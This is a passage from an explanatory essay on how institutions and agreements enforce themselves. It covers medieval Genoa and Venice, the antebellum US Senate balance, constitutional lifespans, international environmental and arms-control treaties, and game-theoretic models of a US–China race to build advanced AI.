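Greif also cites where merchants signed their contracts. One notary's records from 1155–64 show that 88% of overseas contracts were signed in public places such as churches and markets. In another notary's records, from 1186, 90% were signed in private places, mostly merchants' homes. The change is striking evidence of fear, but the 1186 records predate the first podestà by eight years, so they show the harm done by the civil wars rather than by the system that followed.

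Genoa's podestà system survived for almost 150 years before it broke down in 1339, so a self-undermining institution can evidently last a long time. In the 200 years after the breakdown, Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars.

### Venice

Venetian clans had also fought for generations, in their case over the office of doge, the city's elected ruler. In the 11th century, as Byzantine naval power declined and cooperation became more profitable, they began to limit what the winner could gain. From 1032, councils restricted the doge's power, and after 1172 he could not act against his councillors' advice.

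The Venetians chose their doge by a procedure that was very hard to rig. The Great Council drew 30 names by lot, and nine more rounds of lots and delegation followed before a candidate went to the assembly for approval. No family could have two members on a committee, and nobody could vote on a relative. Many other offices had short terms, so they rotated among the clans.

Greif and Laitin think the crucial difference between Genoa and Venice was how they shared the gains from trade. In Genoa a clan's share depended on its strength, but in Venice every important clan got a share whether or not it was well armed. Each Venetian clan expected the others to unite against any clan that tried to seize the city, and each had a stake in joining them. Growing trade therefore gave them more to protect. Because private armies brought little benefit, the clans gradually mattered less and people came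 to think of themselves as Venetians.

This comparison covers only two cities, and Greif and Laitin acknowledge that Venice probably began with more equal clans and had a series of able leaders, either of which might explain much of the contrast. Venice's institutions also became less open, remaining stable but benefiting fewer people. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler describe how a small group of very rich merchants began to shut others out in 1297.

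### Free states and slave states

The United States kept its constitution for over 70 years before the Civil War. In *American Civil War Project* (2002), Weingast attributes this to an informal rule that gave slaveholders a reason to stay. The constitution protected slavery in several ways, but an antislavery majority might have overcome all these protections. Slave and free states were equal in number from 1796, and under the informal rule Congress admitted new states in pairs until 1850. Each side therefore had half the Senate and could veto any national law.

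This veto deterred most Northern politicians from attacking slavery, because an attack could not succeed and would hurt those who attempted it. The rule thus lowered the stakes of national politics for slaveholders, which is one of Weingast's conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. It did so by protecting the enslavement of people who had no part in the bargain and who numbered nearly four million by 1860.

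The rule had to be extended whenever the country grew, and three major crises arose over how to extend it. Politicians settled the first two with the compromises of 1820 and 1850. By then the rule was getting harder to maintain. The growth of cotton farming had raised the price of slaves so much that slavery was no longer profitable in the West, where the new states would be. Mass immigration from the mid-1840s also made the North grow faster than the South. Democratic leaders tried to restore the balance by admitting Kansas as a slave state, but failed.

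Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying any Southern state. He opposed the spread of slavery but promised to leave it alone where it existed. Weingast argues that this promise gave slaveholders little assurance, even if they believed him, because he couldn't bind the next president. Eleven of the 15 slave states seceded.

Greif and Laitin's theory fits part of this story. The rule required a new slave state for every free one, so each pair used up some of the land where slavery could spread, and the political peace helped the cotton economy to grow. But immigrants would probably have favoured the North even without the rule. The rule seems to have failed partly because it undermined itself and partly because of outside change. Mittal and Weingast argue that self-enforcing democracy returned after the Civil War removed slavery as an issue, though only for white men.

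### How long constitutions last

Case studies can't show how common such failures are. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) covers the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of these 792 constitutions, 192 were still in force, 518 had been replaced, and 82 had been formally suspended. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% last to age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years.

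Coups, defeat in war and turns towards authoritarian rule made constitutions more likely to be replaced, but design mattered too. The biggest differences came from courts with the power to interpret the constitution and from easy amendment. A constitution one standard deviation above the average in ease of amendment had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation below it. Approval by a referendum or an elected convention also helped, but only in democracies.

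The US constitution has lasted even though it is hard to amend. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking and eating about two pounds of chocolate a week.

The link between easier amendment and longer survival would make sense if constitutions need to adjust before changing conditions make compliance unattractive. But Elkins and colleagues also expected it for a less reassuring reason. A president who wants to stay in office too long has no need to replace a constitution that he can easily amend. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their term limits relaxed in this way, and those constitutions appear in the data as survivors.

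These figures measure how long a constitution's text lasts, but people may ignore a text that nobody has replaced. Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution, while the Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions and remained authoritarian throughout. The data do not directly measure whether officials complied, or whether they did so because they feared a response. Public approval might help a constitution last because it makes it easier for citizens to coordinate, as Weingast's theory suggests, or because people feel bound by what they voted for.

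The data also don't settle whether constitutions reinforce themselves. The risk of replacement generally falls with age, although it peaks at around ten and 35 years. The decline could occur because constitutions gain strength as people get used to them, or because weak ones are replaced first. In an article summarised by PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, Mittal and Weingast conclude from the high failure rate that a democratic constitution must be self-enforcing to last, meaning that those who could disrupt democracy choose not to. Almost any surviving democracy would meet that definition, so data on how long constitutions last cannot test the claim.

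### Can anyone see decay coming?

After an institution collapses, it is easy to find some condition that had been getting worse. In *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, Pollock quotes a review objecting that outcomes in game-theoretic accounts of institutions depend on beliefs and norms nobody can observe, so the same visible facts fit very different equilibria. In *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, Levi and Weingast concede that the balance rule was unique and that nobody can directly test the main claim about it. They recommend testing the model's other predictions.

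Hindsight influences explanations even when researchers have hundreds of cases. In 2007 Elkins and colleagues expected long, detailed constitutions to fail sooner, but found that they lasted slightly longer. By 2009 they listed detail among the things that help a constitution survive.

Greif and Laitin accept that their theory will remain partly circular until someone tests it on facts they did not use to build it. They suggest checking whether marriage between clans became more common in Venice than in Genoa, as their theory implies.

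Still, people sometimes see decay as it happens. Anyone could count the states in the Senate, and in March 1850 the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun warned that the balance between the sections was already gone. The timing of a breakdown is much harder to predict. In the worked example, an observer could watch the threshold rise from 0.5 to 0.8 without knowing how patient the parties were. A Genoese in 1163 could see that the city was richer and the clans better armed, but could not know that the emperor would fail to arrive the next year.

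Foreseeing that an institution will fail does not always save it. Someone who sees that deterrence is about to fail may prefer to keep quiet and strike first. If everyone sees it, cooperation may end sooner, unless they can agree on a new arrangement in time, as the Genoese did in 1194.

Greif and Laitin also made a forecast about Estonia, where politics divided Estonians from Russian speakers. They expected the division to undermine itself, because Estonian had high status and young Russian speakers gained by learning it. As more of them assimilated, ethnicity would matter less in politics and class might take its place. They did not say how long this would take.

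## How can states keep an agreement that no higher power enforces?

The clans of Genoa could hire a governor with his own soldiers, but states have nobody to hire. A state injured by a broken treaty can complain to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to accept the court's punishment. States can also refuse to sign. A treaty therefore has to make both joining and complying worthwhile.

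In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett set out the standard theory of treaties that no higher power enforces. He studied countries that share a resource such as clean air. Each country gains when the others pollute less but would rather not pay for its own cuts, so they face a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He concluded that self-enforcing treaties can do little to help when many countries share the resource.

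### Four signatories, however many countries

Suppose that when a country restrains itself, it gives up 10, and every country, including itself, gains 3. No country will restrain itself alone, because it would give up 10 to gain 3. If ten countries all restrained themselves, each would get 30 − 10 = 20.

Countries first decide whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group. If *k* countries sign and restrain themselves, each gets 3*k* − 10. Three signatories wouldn't restrain themselves, because each would get −1, but four would, because each would get 2.

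A treaty of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. A fifth country would get 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out. The stable size is four however many countries there are. With ten countries, the treaty produces a total gain of 80 out of a possible 200, or 40%, and with a hundred, it produces 1,160 out of a possible 29,000, or 4%.

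All ten countries could instead sign and threaten to abandon restraint forever if anyone cheats. In theory, this threat deters any country with a discount factor above about 0.26. But if one country did leave, the other nine would get 17 each by continuing without it and nothing by carrying out their threat, so they would want to renegotiate. Barrett's paper also models treaties as repeated games in which the punishments have to survive renegotiation, and reaches the same conclusion.

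Countries can usually choose how much to cut pollution as well as whether to cut it. A paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through a version of Barrett's model that allows for this. Three of the ten countries sign and earn 4,600 each, compared with 3,800 without a treaty, while the seven outsiders earn 6,200 each. If all ten cooperated, each would earn 20,000, so the treaty captures only about 12% of the possible gain. When a member leaves, the others cut their pollution by less. This punishment is credible because it is in their own interest, but it is too small to keep more than three countries in the treaty.

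Large treaties are possible, but mainly when countries have little to gain from cooperating. In the simple example, the number of signatories is the smallest group that benefits from joint restraint. If each country's restraint is worth 1.05 to every country instead of 3, all ten must take part for the benefit to each to exceed its cost of 10. All ten then sign, and each is better off by 0.5. Barrett found the same pattern in a more general model, where a large treaty forms only if full cooperation would be hardly any better than none.

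The model doesn't determine which countries sign. Every country would rather be one of the six outsiders, who get 12, than one of the four members, who get 2. The FAO paper suggests that differences between countries help settle who signs, because those with the most to gain have a reason to sign first.

### Changing the game

One remedy is a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only if enough countries join. If the clause requires all ten, each country gets 20 by joining and 0 by refusing, so they all join. But suppose nine have ratified and the tenth holds out. The nine can still get 17 each by dropping the clause. If the tenth country expects them to do that, it can expect 27 by staying out, compared with 20 by joining.

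The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, could not take effect until a substantial number of countries had ratified it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) found that this requirement did little to change anyone's behaviour. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their carbon "sinks", such as forests, as a condition for joining. They got it, which kept them in the treaty but reduced its effect on emissions.

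Trade measures can do more. Suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that this costs an outsider 1 for every country in the treaty. (The table ignores what it costs the members.)

| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Staying out and losing trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| 8 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
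| 9 | 20 | 27 | 18 |

A country still does better to stay out of the treaty if six or fewer others are in it, but does better to join if eight or nine are. A treaty of four countries remains stable, but so does a treaty of all ten. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that sanctions make the decision to join resemble a coordination game, even though the underlying problem is still a prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty is then to get enough countries to join at the start.

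The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade between members and non-members in the chemicals it controls and in products containing them. By 2008 its members had never had to impose this ban. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because a ban would have stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. He is less hopeful about enforcing a climate treaty with broad trade sanctions, because sanctions harsh enough to change a country's behavior may be too costly to impose, and the target may retaliate.

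Side payments achieve little by themselves. In the example, the four members would gain 12 between them from a fifth country's restraint, and the fifth needs only 7 to join, so they can afford to pay it. But once there are five members, the treaty no longer depends on any one of the original four. If one leaves while the others carry on, it gets 12 instead of the 3.25 it would have left after paying its share. Barrett argues that payments to developing countries under the Montreal Protocol shifted the problem in a similar way, because rich countries that already had a way to hold one another to their own cuts now also had to hold one another to paying.

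A country that joins an agreement may still not comply with it. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit before agreeing to that period's terms, or exceed the limit again and postpone the penalty. Barrett contrasts this with a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. After the WTO ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared its own on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones would have taken effect.

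That threat worked because the EU could hurt the United States without hurting anyone else. A country that pollutes more to punish a polluter harms everybody. Trade agreements are therefore much easier to enforce than agreements about the atmosphere, even though both involve many countries.

Barrett argues more broadly that a treaty needs wide participation, good compliance and substantial cuts, and that negotiators who improve one of these often weaken another. The UN's 1992 climate convention had nearly every country as a member and a perfect record of compliance, but it did not require any of them to reduce emissions.

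### What does high compliance prove?

Many scholars of international law are more optimistic about treaties. The managerial school, led by Chayes and Chayes (*On compliance*, 1993), holds that states generally intend to keep their agreements. It attributes most failures to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or economic and social changes that states can't control. Its remedy is to clarify the rules, help the country comply and make everyone's conduct more visible. It sees little role for sanctions because they are expensive and only powerful states can use them.

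Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but dispute what it proves. They imagine a school board member checking whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Similarly, compliance may be high because states choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break.

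Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and discount the future at 5% per period. A threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Deeper cuts make cheating more rewarding, so they require longer punishments. Even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

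Much of the history they review fits this. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building. A second agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Trade agreements did become deeper, but governments also made it easier to punish violators.

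The two schools disagree about why compliance improved under a treaty on oil pollution from ships. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. Governments then required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all of them did. The managerial school attributes the improvement to visibility, because an inspector in port can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Visibility and the threat of detention increased at the same time, so this case can't separate their effects, but it suggests that visibility helps most when someone is ready to act on what they see.

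Chayes and Chayes wrote before this critique, but their article anticipates part of it. They say that nobody can establish the general level of compliance empirically, so "states keep their treaties" and "states cheat when it suits them" are starting assumptions rather than findings. They also argue that governments would not put so much work into treaties unless they expected to be bound by them. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Downs and colleagues, who would expect governments to work just as hard on treaties that require little change.

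Depth is also hard to measure, because it depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty, partly because Barrett doubted in 1994 that it had improved much on what countries would have done anyway. Its members tightened it repeatedly over the following years, and by 2008 Barrett thought that it had made a huge difference and that protecting the ozone layer looked easy only in hindsight. The arms treaties signed as the Cold War ended are hard to judge for the same reason. One cut strategic warheads by 40%, but the Soviet system that might otherwise have kept building them was collapsing.

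### Patience makes states bargain harder

If fear of cheating kept treaties shallow, leaders should be unhappy about it and looking for better ways to enforce them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complains that Downs and colleagues never show that leaders are doing either. He thinks states often fail to agree because each is holding out for better terms, rather than because it fears cheating.

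In his model, two states must first choose between two deals and then enforce the one they choose. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out until one gives in, and both lose by waiting. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in the earlier examples, a long "shadow of the future", meaning that the states care a lot about later payoffs, makes the deal easier to enforce. But it also makes the choice of deal more important, because the states care more about the later benefits of getting the terms they prefer.

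Let *x* and *y* be what the first state gets each year from its preferred deal and from the other one, with the second state getting 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. Each year without a deal costs the two states *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait is

$$t = \frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1 + c_1 + c_2 - (x-y)\,]}.$$

If *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and costs are 5 each, the states can expect to wait one year at an annual discount rate of 10%, two years at 5% and ten years at 1%. When the discount rate halves, a deal can also survive twice as long a delay in detecting cheating, so greater patience makes an agreement more durable but also postpones it.

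Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. Both superpowers expected to face each other for decades, so the usual theory predicts that they would find a way to limit their weapons, but they had an arms race instead. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, used reasoning very close to the model's in a memo of June 1955. He argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return.

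Fearon acknowledges that the theory has limits. States can usually offer compromises instead of choosing between two fixed deals, and models that allow this give no clear answer about delay. It is also hard to measure how patient a government is. Finally, the negotiations we see are misleading, because states won't bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. The talks that do take place will tend to be about terms, even if fear of cheating has prevented many others.

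### Inspectors can also be spies

States that fear cheating can inspect each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are the sticking point in arms agreements, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting, or how to build weapons that beat its own.

Suppose that a state gains 6 from secret arming if inspectors miss it and loses 4 if they catch it. The state will comply if the chance of detection, *p*, is at least 60%. Now suppose that keeping the deal is worth 2 to the inspecting state, while attacking is worth 10*p* − 5, because better inspections also make an attack more effective. The inspecting state will keep the deal if *p* is at most 70%, so the agreement holds when *p* is between 60% and 70%. But if inspectors learn more military secrets, so that attacking is worth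 14*p* − 5, the upper limit drops to 50%, and no level of inspection will keep both states in the deal.

Coe and Vaynman draw a surprising conclusion from their own model. If inspections gave away nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gets no more than it would have got by arming openly with no deal at all. Both sides can therefore share what they save by not arming. On this view, the lack of trust between rivals matters less than the other secrets that happen to be in the same place as the weapons. (Inspectors of AI data centres would face this problem if military and commercial work ran on the same machines.)

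Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but to prove it he would have had to let inspectors into his palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme, and into the office that had concealed the earlier ones. That office also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

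Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship because it took years and usually happened in the open. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want inspections to show France how weak British forces were. But Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, and that one Japanese cruiser was 20% bigger than announced. Coe and Vaynman reply, in effect, that outsiders would have noticed any violation large enough to matter, as the British Admiralty believed at the time.

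During the Cold War, the two superpowers agreed mostly on limits that each could check for itself. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected to inspectors because he expected them to spy. When the American envoy Averell Harriman assured him that they would not, Khrushchev replied that a mouse that comes into a room with cheese in it will go for the cheese. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count launchers from space.

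Fearon explains the same arms race differently from Coe and Vaynman. He accepts that monitoring was a real obstacle before satellites, but he thinks American officials often complained about monitoring when they really disliked the terms. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants to stay ahead should prefer a deal that preserves its lead and lets it spend less. That is true if the two sides can agree on how big the lead is, but Fearon expects them to fight over exactly that. The two theories are compatible, and the record of the 1950s supports both.

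The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the last two centuries. The trade-off they describe clearly mattered in some very large cases, although we can't tell from this how much of that money better inspections would have saved. They suggest that the trade-off should be less severe between open societies, which have fewer secrets to lose, and where better sensors let each side watch from a distance. A neutral inspector could also help if both sides trust it not to pass on what it sees, but that may be hard to arrange after Iraq. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) still lists proving compliance without helping spies among the main technical challenges for arms control.

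Careful design can sometimes let states check compliance without exposing their secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles that would let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it later realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have that access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed less intrusive inspections. Inspectors could monitor one missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its forces.

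## Is restraint in AI ever in a rival state's own interest?

Inspections can help only if each state would hold back once it knew its rival was doing the same. Whether the United States and China would do so in AI depends on how much each expects to gain by winning and how much it fears a catastrophe. Published models of an AI race give different results on restraint mainly because they use different values for those outcomes.

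*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets up the model that later authors have built on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

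Suppose there are *n* teams, capability varies between 0 and μ, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams will choose full safety without any agreement. Knowing more makes things worse. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

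At full enmity, a team considers losing to a rival exactly as bad as a disaster, so a team about to lose is no worse off if its recklessness causes one. No team can stop the others from building the AI by agreeing to wait. Later papers change one or both of these assumptions.

### When racing stops paying

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Getting there first is worth *A*, and coming second is worth *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates,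 both lose *c* because of the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If *c* is less than 2, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 2, each country does best by matching its rival, so they are in a coordination game. In general, the threshold for *c* is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is what a country gains by accelerating when its rival is restrained.

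However large *c* is, a country still does better to accelerate if its rival does, because Abraham and colleagues assume the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They accept that a second racer might add to it. Restraint therefore always requires some confidence in the rival. With these numbers, a country should keep to the baseline if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 2/*c*, which is 67% when *c* is 3 but only 20% when *c* is 10.

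The repeated version ends when AGI arrives, and each round has probability *p* of passing without it. Suppose *c* is 1, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and *p* is 0.9. Both countries play the grim strategy, so each accelerates permanently if the other ever does. Keeping the agreement is worth 6. A cheater has a 10% chance that AGI arrives while it alone is accelerating, which is worth 7, and a 90% chance that its rival joins in, which is worth 5. Cheating is therefore worth 5.2 on average, less than keeping the agreement, so the agreement holds.

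This generously assumes that the rival notices within one round and that the cheater keeps no lead from the round in which it ran ahead. A breakout that won a lasting lead would be much more tempting. The example also leaves out what countries earn from ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives. If accelerating earned a country just 0.1 more per round than the baseline, cheating would be worth 6.1 and the agreement would fail. So a government might break the agreement for economic growth, even if it didn't care about beating anyone.

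Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is gloomier. It models the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which joint cooperation gives the most economic growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse, even though repeated play usually helps cooperation. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of the technology. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the same RAND centre that published Abraham and colleagues, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

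### The case for a trust dilemma

Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a bad idea. If superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed rival that was falling behind would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project succeeded. If the rival could steal the leader's work, it might not need to attack, but the leader would lose its advantage. A system that powerful would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, they would have enough power to overturn democracy at home.

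Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which both sides like joint restraint best but will race if they expect the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. They infer that an agreement could survive even if verification were far from perfect. That follows if the real payoffs are similar, but the threshold is this low only because a state gains so little by racing alone.

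Another example shows why a state might race despite the danger. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the United States still did not fully trust China.

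A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a simple formula for when racing against a restrained rival stops paying. Let winning be worth *W*, let a catastrophe cost *D*, and let *q* be the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when

$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to justify restraint. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless the risk is well above 50%, because a state that has held back can't retaliate once its rival has succeeded. By the formula, Ash's figure would be right only for a state that thinks winning is at least as good as a catastrophe is bad.

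The formula doesn't include the harm from losing to the rival, so fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That harm does affect how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15%, winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. If losing is worth −1, a state should hold back when it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 84% sure. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strong assurances, but not a reason to think that no agreement could hold.

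### Four situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in one model, where the result can be a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. (Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) Two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine which choice is better.

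- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so *C* = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result harder to predict from the states' capabilities.

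A state that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. Racing also gives a state a boost of 0.15, measured on the same scale as the capability gap.

Take two evenly matched states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.50. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, so its payoff is

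$$0.82\,(0.85 - 0.15\,C).$$

This comes to 0.57 if *C* is 1, which makes racing better, and 0.33 if *C* is 3, which makes pausing better. The table gives one state's payoffs for these values of *C* and for a much higher one.

| *C* | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival races | Pause, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
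| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. At *C* = 3, each state prefers to match the other (Trust), and a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will. At *C* = 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival races, because a second racer would only make a catastrophe more likely (Safe Harmony). Preemption changes to Trust at about *C* = 1.6, and Trust to Safe Harmony at about *C* = 8.9.

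Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on two surveys of AI researchers, but the figure is a judgement because neither survey produces it directly. In one, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the other, which was earlier, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. If the risk were 5%, and the boost from racing correspondingly smaller, *C* would have to reach 2.9 instead of 1.6 before joint pausing became stable.

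The word "pause" is also slightly misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins. The calculations therefore compare reckless with careful development. Under a lasting ban, neither state would win, and each would have to decide how much it valued a world without superintelligence.

### A leader and a laggard

The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The table compares an even match with one in which the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, again with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

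| *C* | Evenly matched states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

At *C* = 3, evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause, but a state far behind would not take part. Racing while the leader pauses raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The leader still prefers to pause, because it will probably win anyway and would rather not take a 15% risk.

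At *C* = 5, however, a big lead helps. The leader will pause whatever the laggard does, so the laggard knows it can safely pause too, and neither has to trust the other. Whether a lead makes an agreement more or less likely depends on how much the laggard fears a catastrophe. Policies meant to slow a rival down may therefore make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less so, because they widen the lead.

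### How much is winning worth?

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause when *C* is at least 0.8, rather than at least 1.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's systems but not one whose systems were only slightly worse. The leader might therefore need a large lead, which would be hard to build and keep. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, and AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

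The usual argument against restraint is that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead would quickly become a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it easier to lose control of AI, and a state that lost control of its AI would not dominate its rivals. They say that none of these considerations is conclusive.

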